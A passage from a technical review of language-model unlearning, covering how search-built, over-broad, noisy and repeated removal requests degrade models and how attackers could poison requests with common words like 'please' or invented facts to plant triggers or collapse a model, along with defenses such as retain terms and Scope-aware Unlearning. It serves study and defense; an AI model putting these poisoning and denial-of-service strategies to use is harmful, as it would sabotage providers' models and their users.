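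LLaMA's BBH score fell to about zero under RMU with every search-built set. Many BBH tasks are multiple choice, so even guessing would score above zero, and LLaMA was probably producing text that the scorer couldn't read as an answer. With the set built by keyword search of pretraining text, LLaMA's GSM8K score fell from 51 to about 2, but its HumanEval+ score was almost unchanged at 31, so a provider who tested only programming ability would have missed the damage.

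Under UNDIAL and RMU, unlearning the search-built sets did more damage to average ability than unlearning the test passages in 16 of the 18 combinations of model, method and search, although the search-built sets were always smaller. The text around the lyrics seems to have damaged the models more than the lyrics did.

The content of that text may matter. Under UNDIAL, the average BBH loss was 1.8 points with the keyword search of pretraining text and 10.9 points with the same search of the OLMo sample, where some of the retrieved text may resemble a reasoning test. But the OLMo search also returned about twice as many examples, so the larger loss could be due to the content, the number of examples, or both.

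SimNPO showed the opposite pattern. It did little damage with the search-built sets and also suppressed few of the requested passages. Its formula suggests why. With the settings used here, the forget loss gives an example the weight

$$\frac{2\bar p^{\,2}}{1+\bar p^{\,2}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens. A memorised lyric with $\bar p = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.90, while ordinary prose with $\bar p = 0.1$ gets 0.02. The push on each token also grows with $1-p$, as in the worked example with one word, which partly offsets the difference. After both effects, a token in the lyric still receives about five times the push of a token in the prose. UNDIAL and RMU have no such weight, so they do not spare the prose in this way.

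If this inference is right, SimNPO gives some protection against padding that the model predicts poorly, but much less against a stock phrase or famous quotation, which the model predicts almost as well as a memorised lyric.

Jha and colleagues did not test GA. On MUSE, a copyright benchmark of news and books, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that GA reduced the model's knowledge of the retained material to about zero, even when combined with training on a retain set.

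### Works nobody asked to remove

Before unlearning, LLaMA could reproduce 599 passages from the 50 requested works and 11,130 from all the others. SimNPO with the test passages eliminated both groups, so the model lost about 19 unrequested passages for each requested one. Every combination of method and forget set in the second table that suppressed more than half of the requested passages also suppressed at least 66 per cent of the rest.

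On LLaMA, SimNPO with the search-built sets reduced requested passages by 17 to 29 per cent and passages from other works by 51 to 56 per cent. The selection of works may explain this difference. The requested works were selected because the model knew them unusually well, while many of the others probably had a few passages just above the threshold, which a small disturbance would push below it.

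The threshold makes this measure very sensitive to changes in perplexity. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of a model's token probabilities, so a rise of only 10 per cent reduces the probability of a 25-token passage by a factor of $1.1^{25}\approx 11$. A passage with $p_z = 0.01$ would then no longer count as extractable, although the model still predicts nearly every word of it.

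Rises of that size occur even without unusual overlap. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, divided among ten subject areas. With GA on LLaMA 3.1 8B, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original level on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4 times on unrelated subjects. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the three groups fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forgotten passages much less, to between 1.05 and 1.65 times the original.

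Jha and colleagues link the suppression of other works to shared text, since the documents that support one song often support others. Shared text may be part of the cause, but a slight, general decline in the model's ability to recite anything would produce similar figures, and the retain set contained no lyrics to prevent it. The UNDIAL results fit a general decline better, because UNDIAL suppressed between 79 and 87 per cent of other works' passages whichever forget set it used.

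How much this matters depends on what someone needs from the model. A provider worried about lawsuits might welcome a model that no longer recites any song, but a user who wants an accurate quotation from Poe or *The Communist Manifesto*, both of which are in the benchmark, would not want it to lose the ability to recite those texts.

The models mostly retained factual knowledge about the works, but SimNPO with the test passages lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the factual questions by 21.9 points, from 34.7 to 12.8. The average drop across all six models was 6.5 points.

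### Shared passages in a malicious request

These results suggest another attack that, like the one by Li and colleagues, needs no inserted text. An attacker could request removal of a real work whose wording is common elsewhere, such as a song built from stock phrases or a book full of famous quotations, and the request would look exactly like one made in good faith. If the provider then searched its own corpus to build the forget set, the search would add the padding. With the requested works and the method held fixed, the choice of text alone raised the average loss from 0 to 5.3 points under UNDIAL and from 5.9 to 20.5 under RMU.

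The evidence does not show that sharing causes the harm. Jha and colleagues did not compare much-quoted works with obscure ones, and they treat overlap with the corpus as a diagnostic sign rather than a cause. A fair test would compare two requests that are equally long and equally well memorised, and differ only in how widely other documents repeat their text. No one scored the same question with and without a shared phrase, as Ren and colleagues did with "please", so it is unknown whether any phrase became a trigger. The losses on BBH and GSM8K are general damage that a routine benchmark would catch.

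*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing, through a controlled experiment. It uses five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list, about 120 invented professors. All five describe the same 60 professors, and each also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. The researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B on all five documents, then unlearned one with nine variants of GA, NPO, RMU and other methods. A model that had never seen that document should still know the 60 shared professors from the other four.

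Compared with a model retrained without the document, scores on the shared professors fell by 25 to 66 per cent, while general ability fell by 1 to 12 per cent. Some loss was certain, because Jeung and colleagues kept training until the score on professors found only in the retained documents dropped below 70. Comparing the shared and unshared facts that the model was supposed to keep is therefore more informative. With GA, scores fell by 48 per cent on the shared professors and 38 per cent on the unshared ones. Scores fell more on the shared facts under eight of the nine variants and about equally under RMU, even though four retained documents still supported the shared facts.

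Jeung and colleagues deliberately varied the wording between documents, so their result concerns shared facts rather than shared phrases. It suggests that an attacker could make a model lose a well-known fact by including it in a document and requesting the document's removal. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for stock phrases and quotations.

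## Over-broad, noisy and repeated requests

In several of the CleanSlate experiments, the text around the lyrics did more damage than the lyrics. Honest requests can have other flaws too. People may ask a service to erase facts it never held, send incomplete documents, or repeat wording that someone else has already submitted. Some of these flaws are nearly harmless, while others lower a model's performance far beyond the subject of the request.

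### Facts the model never learned

A person who wants their details removed cannot see which ones a model has memorised, so they may list too few or too many. Kim and colleagues reproduced both mistakes with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They used 15 question-and-answer pairs about each author, in three groups of five:

| Pairs per author | Did the model learn them? | Are they in the request? |
|---|---|---|
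| 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | Yes |

Llama-2-7B-Chat learned the first ten pairs about each of these authors and all 20 pairs about each of the other 180. One request contained only the 100 target pairs that the model had learned. The over-broad request added the 100 that it had not been trained on. Kim and colleagues ran plain GA for 60 steps on each request, with no retain set.

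| Score | Before unlearning | Learned facts only | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer, requested facts the model had learned | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Probability of answer, learned facts left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Probability of answer, retained authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| ROUGE-L recall, retained authors | 0.991 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
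| ROUGE-L recall, real authors | 0.886 | 0.776 | 0.750 |

The extra facts hardly helped erase the target, but they lowered the probability of correct answers about retained authors from 0.658 to 0.412. They also made the unlearning much less selective, as the requested facts ended only 0.12 below the retained ones, compared with 0.35 below under the narrower request.

The loss looks much smaller in the model's written answers, where ROUGE-L recall on the retained authors differed by only 0.03 between the two runs. The over-broad request therefore mainly made the model less confident in answers it could still partly write.

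Narrow requests also have a drawback, because erasing five facts about a person did not specifically erase the next five. The learned facts that the request left out became about as unlikely as facts about unrelated authors. An honest requester therefore has a good reason to list everything, including details the model may never have seen.

In the gradient measurements mentioned earlier, the never-learned facts overlapped far more with the retained data than the learned facts did. Each group made up half of the request, so most of the damage probably came from the never-learned half.

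Part of the reason is probably the size of the gradient, since GA pushes harder on words to which the model gives a low probability. At the start of unlearning, a word with a probability of 0.3 would receive about 140 times the push of a word in a learned answer with a probability of about 0.995. Kim and colleagues emphasise the gradient's direction instead. They argue that GA has nothing specific to erase when the model never stored a fact, so the update changes abilities that the model also uses for other answers.

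A second measurement supports the point about direction. Kim and colleagues compared three automatically built forget sets in which 54, 68 and 91 per cent of the facts were absent from the benchmark's own forget set. The cosine between the gradients of the never-learned facts and the retained data was 0.28, 0.46 and 0.84 respectively. This cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, whatever their size. The loss on retained answers rose by 0.11, 0.31 and 3.53.

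However, the full GA runs on these sets did not follow that order. The probability of retained answers was 0.53 after unlearning the set with 91 per cent never-learned facts, 0.37 after the set with 68 per cent, and 0.33 after the benchmark's own forget set, which contained only learned facts. The benchmark's set also erased the target most thoroughly, so the amount of forgetting can matter more than the share of never-learned facts in the request.

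The controlled comparison has a weakness too, because the over-broad request was twice as large. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that larger forget sets on TOFU are harder to unlearn and put more strain on the model's other abilities. Kim and colleagues ran both requests for 60 steps, so the larger one did not receive more updates. Still, a better control would have added 100 *learned* facts instead. The gradient measurements make it unlikely that size explains the whole difference, but they don't show how much it contributed.

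The result suggests that an attacker seeking general damage from a service that used plain GA might do better to pad requests with invented facts than with "please". Models usually predict stock phrases well but invented biographical details poorly. A list of invented details would also look like an ordinary privacy request.

### Missing, reworded and watermarked text

Other impurities seem to matter very little. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) degraded the text of a request in several ways and got nearly the same model each time. Their main test applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, using the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

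One version of the forget set had 30 per cent of its tokens masked at random, as if parts of the document were missing. In another, a language model paraphrased every text. Models also paraphrased the text while adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own output. The watermarks used two schemes, KGW and SynthID.

| Forget set | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on MMLU |
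|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original text | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% masked | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Reworded | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| Watermarked with KGW | 31.3% | 56.9% |
| Watermarked with SynthID | 32.2% | 56.8% |

Unlearning worked well in every case, given that guessing would score 25 per cent on the hazardous questions. It changed MMLU scores by less than two points. The questions the models got wrong after each degraded request overlapped by more than 93 per cent with those they got wrong after the original request.

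The model forgot less when more than about 30 per cent of the tokens were masked. The strongest KGW watermark made the text repetitive and ungrammatical, and accuracy on hazardous questions then fell only to 37.6 per cent, while the MMLU score dropped to 54.6. In a test with NPO on the Harry Potter books, rewording the text lowered the score for knowledge the model should have kept from 57.2 to 50.7, while masking and watermarking lowered it by less than two points.

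Wang and colleagues attribute the general robustness to the key words that remain in the altered text. They had a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity, such as "anthrax" and "Ebola". In one sample passage, 89 per cent of these words remained after masking and 94.5 per cent after rewording. Running RMU on the selected words alone suppressed the hazardous knowledge about as well as running it on the full text.

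These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' because the impurities were different. Masking removes words and rewording replaces them, but neither adds a new subject. For example, a passage about anthrax vaccines is still about anthrax vaccines when a third of its words are masked. The over-broad request, however, added 100 new facts.

The methods and measures differed too. Wang and colleagues used RMU and NPO, both with training on a retain set, while Kim and colleagues used plain GA without one. Multiple-choice accuracy is an insensitive measure of harm, since a model can lose much of its confidence in the right answer and still rank it above the alternatives. Kim and colleagues' results would look almost as reassuring if they had reported only ROUGE scores.

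The noise study also does not contradict the attack with common words. Wang and colleagues say they studied natural noise, not worst-case poisoning. They tested the models only on ordinary prompts, and Ren and colleagues' attack barely changed performance on those either.

The masked set may have contained a trigger by accident. Its printed examples show asterisks in place of the missing words. If the training text also had those asterisks, they would have marked the forget set much as "please" did in the attack. The study didn't test prompts with asterisks, so any such effect would have gone unnoticed.

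### How little text is enough

An attacker may control only a small part of the text that a provider unlearns. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning a small part of a forget set can have most of the effect of unlearning the whole set. They drew random subsets of the WMDP and MUSE forget sets and unlearned each subset alone, using more training passes than usual.

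Unlearning the full biology set with RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 64.7 to 30.5 per cent, and unlearning a random 5 per cent of it lowered accuracy to 28.0. MMLU ended at 57.5 with the full set and 56.7 with the subset. Even 1 per cent of the set was enough for RMU, while NPO needed about 5 per cent. More elaborate ways of choosing the subset worked little or no better than random selection.

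The smallest subset, 1 per cent of the text, needed more than 70 passes, compared with the usual single pass over the full set. Seventy passes over 1 per cent of the text present about 0.7 times as many examples as one full pass, so the total amount of training stayed roughly the same while the variety of the text fell sharply.

The number of poisoned examples a model sees helps to estimate what a small poisoned share might do. If a share $s$ of a request is poisoned and the provider makes $E$ passes over it, the model sees as many poisoned examples as in $sE$ passes over a fully poisoned request of the same size. Ren and colleagues altered a third of their examples and made ten passes, equivalent to about 3.3 fully poisoned passes. With a share of 5 per cent, ten passes would be equivalent to 0.5. That is close to the amount that was enough for RMU, so a share well below a third might still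 create a trigger.

The comparison favours the attacker, though. Pal and colleagues trained on the subset alone, but in a mixed request the other 95 per cent would compete for the same updates. They also did not plant anything or test a trigger. They suspect that the effect depends on redundancy, because the texts in these benchmarks resemble one another, and expect it to be weaker with independent texts. This reservation applies less to padding, since a stock phrase is identical each time it appears.

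Pal and colleagues also unlearned only the keywords that OpenAI's o1 model had selected from each subset. After 300 passes, this produced most, but not all, of the effect of unlearning the full subset. A few specialised terms therefore seem to drive the unlearning. But "please" could have the same influence in a request where only the forget questions are polite, so an attacker might still be able to rely on common words.

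### Overlapping requests

A service will also receive more than one request over a model's lifetime, and many will share wording. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, argue that this overlap gradually destroys common words. Two letters that begin "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" share three words out of four. If $n$ such requests produce nearly the same gradient $g$, their combined update is

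$$g_{\text{total}} \approx n\,g$$

Over n requests, gradients of equal length add up to n times the length of one if they point in the same direction, but only $\sqrt{n}$ times if they are at right angles to one another. After 100 requests, these factors are 100 and 10. The part of the gradient that comes from shared wording pushes in the same direction with every request, while the part that comes from each name pushes in its own direction only once. In this model, the probability of the shared words falls towards zero, and the language model can no longer make the distinctions that depend on them.

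Xu and colleagues present this as an idealised argument. They take similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) as a sign that two texts' gradients are aligned, and they estimate the curve of falling probabilities rather than measuring it for particular words.

The process could easily go unnoticed, because no single letter would look padded. In the earlier worked example, thirty occurrences were enough for GA to suppress a common word almost completely. The arithmetic is the same whether one letter contains "please" thirty times or thirty letters each contain it once, because each update starts from the model left by the previous one.

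NPO would protect the word only if the provider kept the original model as the reference. If the provider used the latest model as the reference for each new request, the NPO weight would return to 1 each time. A request that contained the word once and received a single update would then affect the word exactly as GA would. But keeping the original model as the reference would slow the erasure of a new secret, because common words that are already suppressed would lower the weight of the whole text.

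Overlap between requests can also make a provider unlearn too much. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier requests may leave the material in a later one partly forgotten. The provider then overshoots by unlearning it at full strength, which they call cascading degradation. They proved a version of this for gradient ascent (GA) on a simple classifier. When two sets of examples are related closely enough, unlearning one first makes the parameters move further when the other is unlearned.

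The cause resembles the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment, since partly forgotten text and never-learned text both have low probabilities.

To test this on a language model, Wuerkaixi and colleagues split TOFU authors into five successive requests and used NPO with a retain set. The model's probability for the answers in each later request dropped substantially before that request arrived. The sequence also lowered model utility more than separate runs that each started from the original model and reached a similar level of forgetting, and the gap grew with each request.

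Wuerkaixi and colleagues' results also show how quickly the damage can build up. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models and smaller requests. The table gives TOFU's model utility after each request. Wuerkaixi and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small open model, with four authors to forget per request, while Belieni and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B with two. Both studies provided a retain set.

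| Study and method | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues, GD | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues, NPO | 0.524 | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
| Belieni and colleagues, GA | 0.667 | 0.641 | 0.517 | 0.380 | 0.393 | 0.224 |
| Belieni and colleagues, NPO | 0.667 | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.592 | 0.548 | 0.456 |
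| Belieni and colleagues, SimNPO | 0.667 | 0.613 | 0.611 | 0.569 | 0.558 | 0.554 |
| Belieni and colleagues, IDK | 0.667 | 0.634 | 0.409 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

A provider who checked the model after the first request would have seen little wrong with most of these methods. SimNPO degraded the least, while IDK collapsed by the third request even though it never reverses the training loss. The IDK model probably refused almost everything. After five requests, its written answers to the forgotten questions scored 0.03 on ROUGE, but when given the start of the correct answer, it still predicted 55 per cent of the next words correctly. Refusals produced the same pattern in Ren and colleagues' attack.

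Belieni and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and their results on real people from RWKU were less regular. With GA, the model's utility fell to 0.004 after the fourth request and recovered to 0.366 after the fifth. With NPO and SimNPO, utility stayed above the original model's score of 0.497 throughout, probably because the retain set contained some of the questions used to measure it.

The problem could be more severe for a publisher with a series of books. Wuerkaixi and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn three Harry Potter books one after another. With NPO and training on a retain set, the ROUGE score fell from 0.69 to 0 on retained text and from 0.76 to 0 on text about general subjects.

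### Hundreds of requests

Xu and colleagues ran much longer sequences of unlearning requests. They generated 600 synthetic items, divided equally among personal information, copyrighted material and harmful content such as rumours. They trained each model on all 600, then made it unlearn up to 300 of them, one request at a time. With GA on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on both the forgotten and the retained items fell sharply within 25 requests, although a single request had done little harm.

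The table shows three models after 300 requests. Retain utility measures how closely each model matches a reference model trained only on the items it was supposed to keep, where 1 is a perfect match. "NPO with penalty" adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model on retained text.

| Model | Method | Retain utility | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Reference model | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
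| | GA | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| | GD | 0.48 | 62.2 | 47.1 |
| | NPO | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| | NPO with penalty | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reference model | 1.00 | 67.0 | 76.4 |
| | GA | 0.00 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| | GD | 0.21 | 24.6 | 1.1 |
| | NPO | 0.07 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| | NPO with penalty | 0.65 | 65.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference model | 1.00 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| | GA | 0.00 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
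| | GD | 0.44 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| | NPO | 0.40 | 72.1 | 57.9 |
| | NPO with penalty | 0.60 | 76.5 | 73.1 |

GA left all three models with a score of zero on GSM8K, and both Llama models scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Under GA, both Llama models' retain utility was zero by 60 requests, while the larger Qwen model's was still 0.68 after 60 requests and reached zero at 180.

The same method could affect closely related models very differently. After 300 requests with NPO, Llama-3-8B still scored 50.8 on GSM8K, but the Instruct version, which has extra training to follow instructions, scored 0. The damage also didn't always grow with more requests. With GD, Llama-3-8B's retain utility was 0.01 after 60 requests and rose to 0.48 by 300, so later updates must have repaired some of the earlier harm.

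Overlap between requests accounts for only part of the decline. Xu and colleagues' framework discards near-duplicate text before unlearning. Removing that step lowered retain utility on Llama-3-8B after 300 requests from 0.71 to 0.63, and the GSM8K score from 57.0 to 55.7. When they instead stopped the framework from choosing a gentler or harsher algorithm for each request, retain utility fell to 0.07 and the GSM8K score to 14.1. In this benchmark, the choice of algorithm mattered much more than duplicated wording.

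Xu and colleagues' threat model also includes a malicious version, in which an attacker poses as an ordinary user and sends requests rapidly until the model collapses. They compare this to a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a website with traffic. They did not test this attack separately. Their 300 requests came from the benchmark in a planned sequence, and nobody had chosen or worded them to do damage. The GA results do show that if a service updated its model after every request, the model could collapse within 60 requests, even if the senders meant no harm.

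A flood of requests would work differently if the service handled them in batches. *ICCU* (2026) describes updating a model for each request as impractical and assumes that providers collect requests and process them in periodic rounds. A thousand requests would then form one large forget set, and the damage would compound with the number of rounds instead of the number of requests. An attacker could still spread the same phrase over many accounts so that no single request looked odd, but none of these studies tested that.

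## Whether training on retained data limits the damage

Training on retained data limits some of the damage, but on its own it doesn't stop a common word from becoming a trigger. Every method in Ren and colleagues' attack experiments already included a retain term, yet utility still collapsed on prompts containing the trigger while barely changing on clean prompts. Retained data helps more when some of the training prompts combine wording from the request with ordinary questions. This restored most of the lost performance on LLaMA but less on Mistral, where it also usually made ordinary answers worse.

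### What a retain term holds in place

A retain term usually takes one of two forms. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss on the retain set, which pushes the model towards the exact words of the retained text. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. For each retained context $x$ it adds

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{w}\pi_\theta(w\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid x)}$$

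where the sum runs over every word $w$ in the vocabulary. The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart. Suppose a retained text continues with "Paris", and the original model gave that word a probability of 0.7. Ordinary training keeps pushing the probability towards 1, while a KL penalty pulls it back to 0.7 from either side.

Both forms act only on contexts that occur in the retain set. In a simple model with one parameter for its response to "please", a retained question without the word has a gradient of exactly zero for that parameter, so only the forget loss changes it. Real models share parameters between words, so some protection will carry over, but it is unreliable. Ren and colleagues likewise note that, in their attack, nothing guarantees that the retained data contains the common words in the forget set.

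A retain term should work better against general collapse, because the collapse shows up on retained text as soon as it begins. Xu and colleagues' results with long sequences of requests only partly fit this. The retain term in GD preserved most of Llama-3-8B's general knowledge but did not prevent the Instruct version from collapsing.

A KL penalty also leaves the model vulnerable to triggers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* applied NPO with a KL penalty on Wikipedia text to Zephyr-7B, which then scored 55.8 per cent on MMLU, close to the original 58.4. When "SARS-CoV-2" replaced one wrong option in each question, the score dropped to 29.4, not far above guessing. The penalty can fail to protect retained knowledge even without a trigger. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a method based on KL divergence cut accuracy on the forget set to 1 per cent, but accuracy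 on the retain set fell by more than 8 per cent. The unlearned model's answers won only 36 per cent of comparisons with the original model's, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality.

More retained text of the same kind may not help much. *RA$^2$* (2026) shrank a retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25, repeating passages to keep the amount of training the same. MMLU scores varied between 52.9 and 56.6 with no steady decline as the set shrank, and the smallest set gave 56.0.

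The content of the retain set seems to matter more. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that mixing different kinds of text related to the forget set worked better than using any single kind. Sentence structure is one thing to vary, since Chang and Lee (2025), cited in *GRACE* (2026), found that unlearning particularly affects text with syntax similar to that of the forget set.

### Retain terms against optimised pictures

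The image experiments look like strong evidence against retain terms. Huang and colleagues repeated their full-access attack on GA with each of the two forms of retain term added. For each set size, the table shows the largest loss of accuracy on retained pictures, in percentage points, among five sets of pictures.

| Pictures in request | CIFAR-10, GA alone | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, KL penalty | ImageNet, GA alone | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, KL penalty |
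|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 70.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 50 | 94.4 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| 100 | 95.5 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

Accuracy still fell by 89 to 97 points with a retain term, and neither form of the term reduced the worst drop by more than about 6 points. With ten ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell further with the retain term than under gradient ascent (GA) alone, probably because the search for harmful pictures happened to go better.

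These results may be weak evidence about text, because unlearning consisted of a single update. Before that update, the unlearned model and the original were identical, so the KL penalty was at its minimum, its gradient was zero, and it could hardly have influenced the result. Ordinary training on the retained pictures could have had little more influence, because the classifier already recognised nearly all of them and its loss on them was small. Huang and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their set-up.

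A language model usually unlearns over many steps, so from the second step a retain term can act against any damage that shows up on retained text. The attacker in these experiments also knew the retain term and searched for pictures that would defeat it, which goes much further than adding "please" to a third of the questions.

### Scope-aware Unlearning

Ren and colleagues propose a remedy aimed at the missing combination of an unlearning signal and an ordinary question. Scope-aware Unlearning joins a prompt from the forget set to a question from the retain set and trains the model to answer the retained question as usual. If a provider is erasing Nikolai Abilov, one such prompt might be "Could you please tell me what inspired Nikolai Abilov? What genre does Adwoa Ampomah write in?", with only the correct genre as the answer. The full objective is

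$$\min_{\theta}\; L_u(\theta)+\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r,\;x_f\in D_f}\big[L_{\text{train}}(y\mid x_f\oplus x;\theta)\big]$$

where $L_u$ is the original unlearning objective, including its retain term, $x_f$ is a forget-set prompt, and $x$ and $y$ are a retained question and its answer. The symbol $\oplus$ joins two texts, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the new term.

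The provider doesn't need to know which word the attacker chose. About a third of the poisoned questions contain "please", so about a third of the joined prompts do too, and the model has to answer normally after all of them. Any other inserted word would also appear in the joined prompts.

The table shows the attacked models first without the new term, then with it. The last column is the score on the authors the model should have forgotten.

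| Model and method | Authors unlearned | Trigger utility | Clean utility | Forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GD | 5% | 0.236 → 0.558 | 0.708 → 0.655 | 0.002 → 0.020 |
| LLaMA, GD | 10% | 0.160 → 0.684 | 0.752 → 0.750 | 0.008 → 0.199 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 5% | 0.552 → 0.672 | 0.777 → 0.699 | 0.247 → 0.203 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 10% | 0.217 → 0.734 | 0.765 → 0.763 | 0.225 → 0.256 |
| LLaMA, IDK | 5% | 0.354 → 0.608 | 0.654 → 0.660 | 0.025 → 0.026 |
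| LLaMA, IDK | 10% | 0.164 → 0.596 | 0.574 → 0.689 | 0.029 → 0.029 |
| Mistral, GD | 5% | 0.183 → 0.307 | 0.443 → 0.411 | 0.021 → 0.016 |
| Mistral, GD | 10% | 0.056 → 0.216 | 0.378 → 0.410 | 0.002 → 0.005 |
| Mistral, NPO | 5% | 0.243 → 0.395 | 0.566 → 0.412 | 0.153 → 0.255 |
| Mistral, NPO | 10% | 0.012 → 0.198 | 0.584 → 0.438 | 0.068 → 0.007 |
| Mistral, IDK | 5% | 0.193 → 0.375 | 0.540 → 0.468 | 0.024 → 0.024 |
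| Mistral, IDK | 10% | 0.192 → 0.373 | 0.515 → 0.455 | 0.027 → 0.029 |

On LLaMA, the new term recovered between 63 per cent and all of the trigger utility that the attack had removed. With GD at 10 per cent, trigger utility reached 0.684, the same as after an honest request.

On Mistral it recovered between 34 and 74 per cent. The worst case was NPO at 10 per cent, which reached only 0.198, compared with 0.556 after an honest request. Clean utility also fell in five of the six Mistral settings, by up to 0.154. Ren and colleagues say their method preserves clean utility, which is roughly true of LLaMA but not of Mistral.

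The other apparent drawback is weaker forgetting, most clearly for LLaMA with GD at 10 per cent, where the score on the forgotten authors rose from 0.008 to 0.199. That increase need not mean the model remembers them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Llama-2-7B retrained without the forgotten authors scored about 0.40 on questions about them because its wrong answers shared words with the right ones. The rise to 0.199 could therefore reflect a change from gibberish to plausible wrong answers.

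Training on retained data worked better on the prose passages of RWKU, even for Mistral. With GD, Mistral's trigger utility rose from 0.289 to 0.797 and its clean utility from 0.559 to 0.835, almost the 0.842 it had before unlearning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the new term reinforces correct answers, and that this helps more in RWKU because the forget and retain sets differ more than in TOFU. With LoRA, trigger utility reached 0.763 for NPO and 0.685 for IDK, both slightly higher than after an honest request. For GD it reached only 0.458, compared with 0.737 after an honest request.

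A provider would also have to choose the weight $\kappa$, for which Ren and colleagues used values from 2 to 40 depending on the model, method and benchmark. The provider couldn't tune $\kappa$ by measuring trigger utility, because it wouldn't know the trigger. The joined prompts also add a third body of text to each training step, which by a rough estimate increases the compute needed for unlearning by at least half.

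Ren and colleagues tested the remedy only against their own attack. An attacker who knew about the remedy might choose different wording, and nobody seems to have tested that.

### Further training on clean text

A provider could instead unlearn first and repair the model afterwards. Ren and colleagues tried this by training the attacked models further on another set of invented books and authors. The table gives the results after a request to erase 10 per cent of TOFU.

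| Model and method | Trigger utility, honest | Trigger utility, attacked | Trigger utility after further training | Forgotten authors, before and after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GD | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.658 | 0.008 → 0.358 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.221 | 0.225 → 0.310 |
| LLaMA, IDK | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.731 | 0.029 → 0.362 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.192 | 0.002 → 0.323 |
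| Mistral, NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.068 → 0.368 |
| Mistral, IDK | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.444 | 0.027 → 0.220 |

Further training repaired the damage from IDK on both models better than Scope-aware Unlearning did, but it had no effect on the damage from NPO on either model. This difference makes sense if the IDK trigger mainly changes the first word of the reply, as the earlier probability scores suggested, because that leaves less to repair than NPO, which had suppressed most of the answer.

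Ren and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that it brings back the erased content and that a second round of training takes a lot of compute. ROUGE scores on the forgotten authors rose in every case, but none passed 0.40, which a model can reach without having seen those authors. Since the extra training text also described invented authors, some of the rise may come from the model relearning how such answers usually read. The concern about erased content returning is still reasonable, because similar training has brought back unlearned biosecurity material, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from ROUGE scores alone.

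### Adding noise to retained representations

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares unlearning to a backdoor attack and bases a defence on that comparison. If a forget-set word acts as a trigger by disturbing the model's internal representation, training with small disturbances might teach the model to tolerate them. The method adds random noise to the original model's representation of each retained text at one layer, then uses the resulting noisy output or representation as the target in the retain loss. It does not require knowing the trigger and adds almost no computation.

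The paper derives an approximate probability that a forget-set word no longer raises the model's loss on an ordinary question:

$$P\approx\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+\lVert g'\rVert/\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

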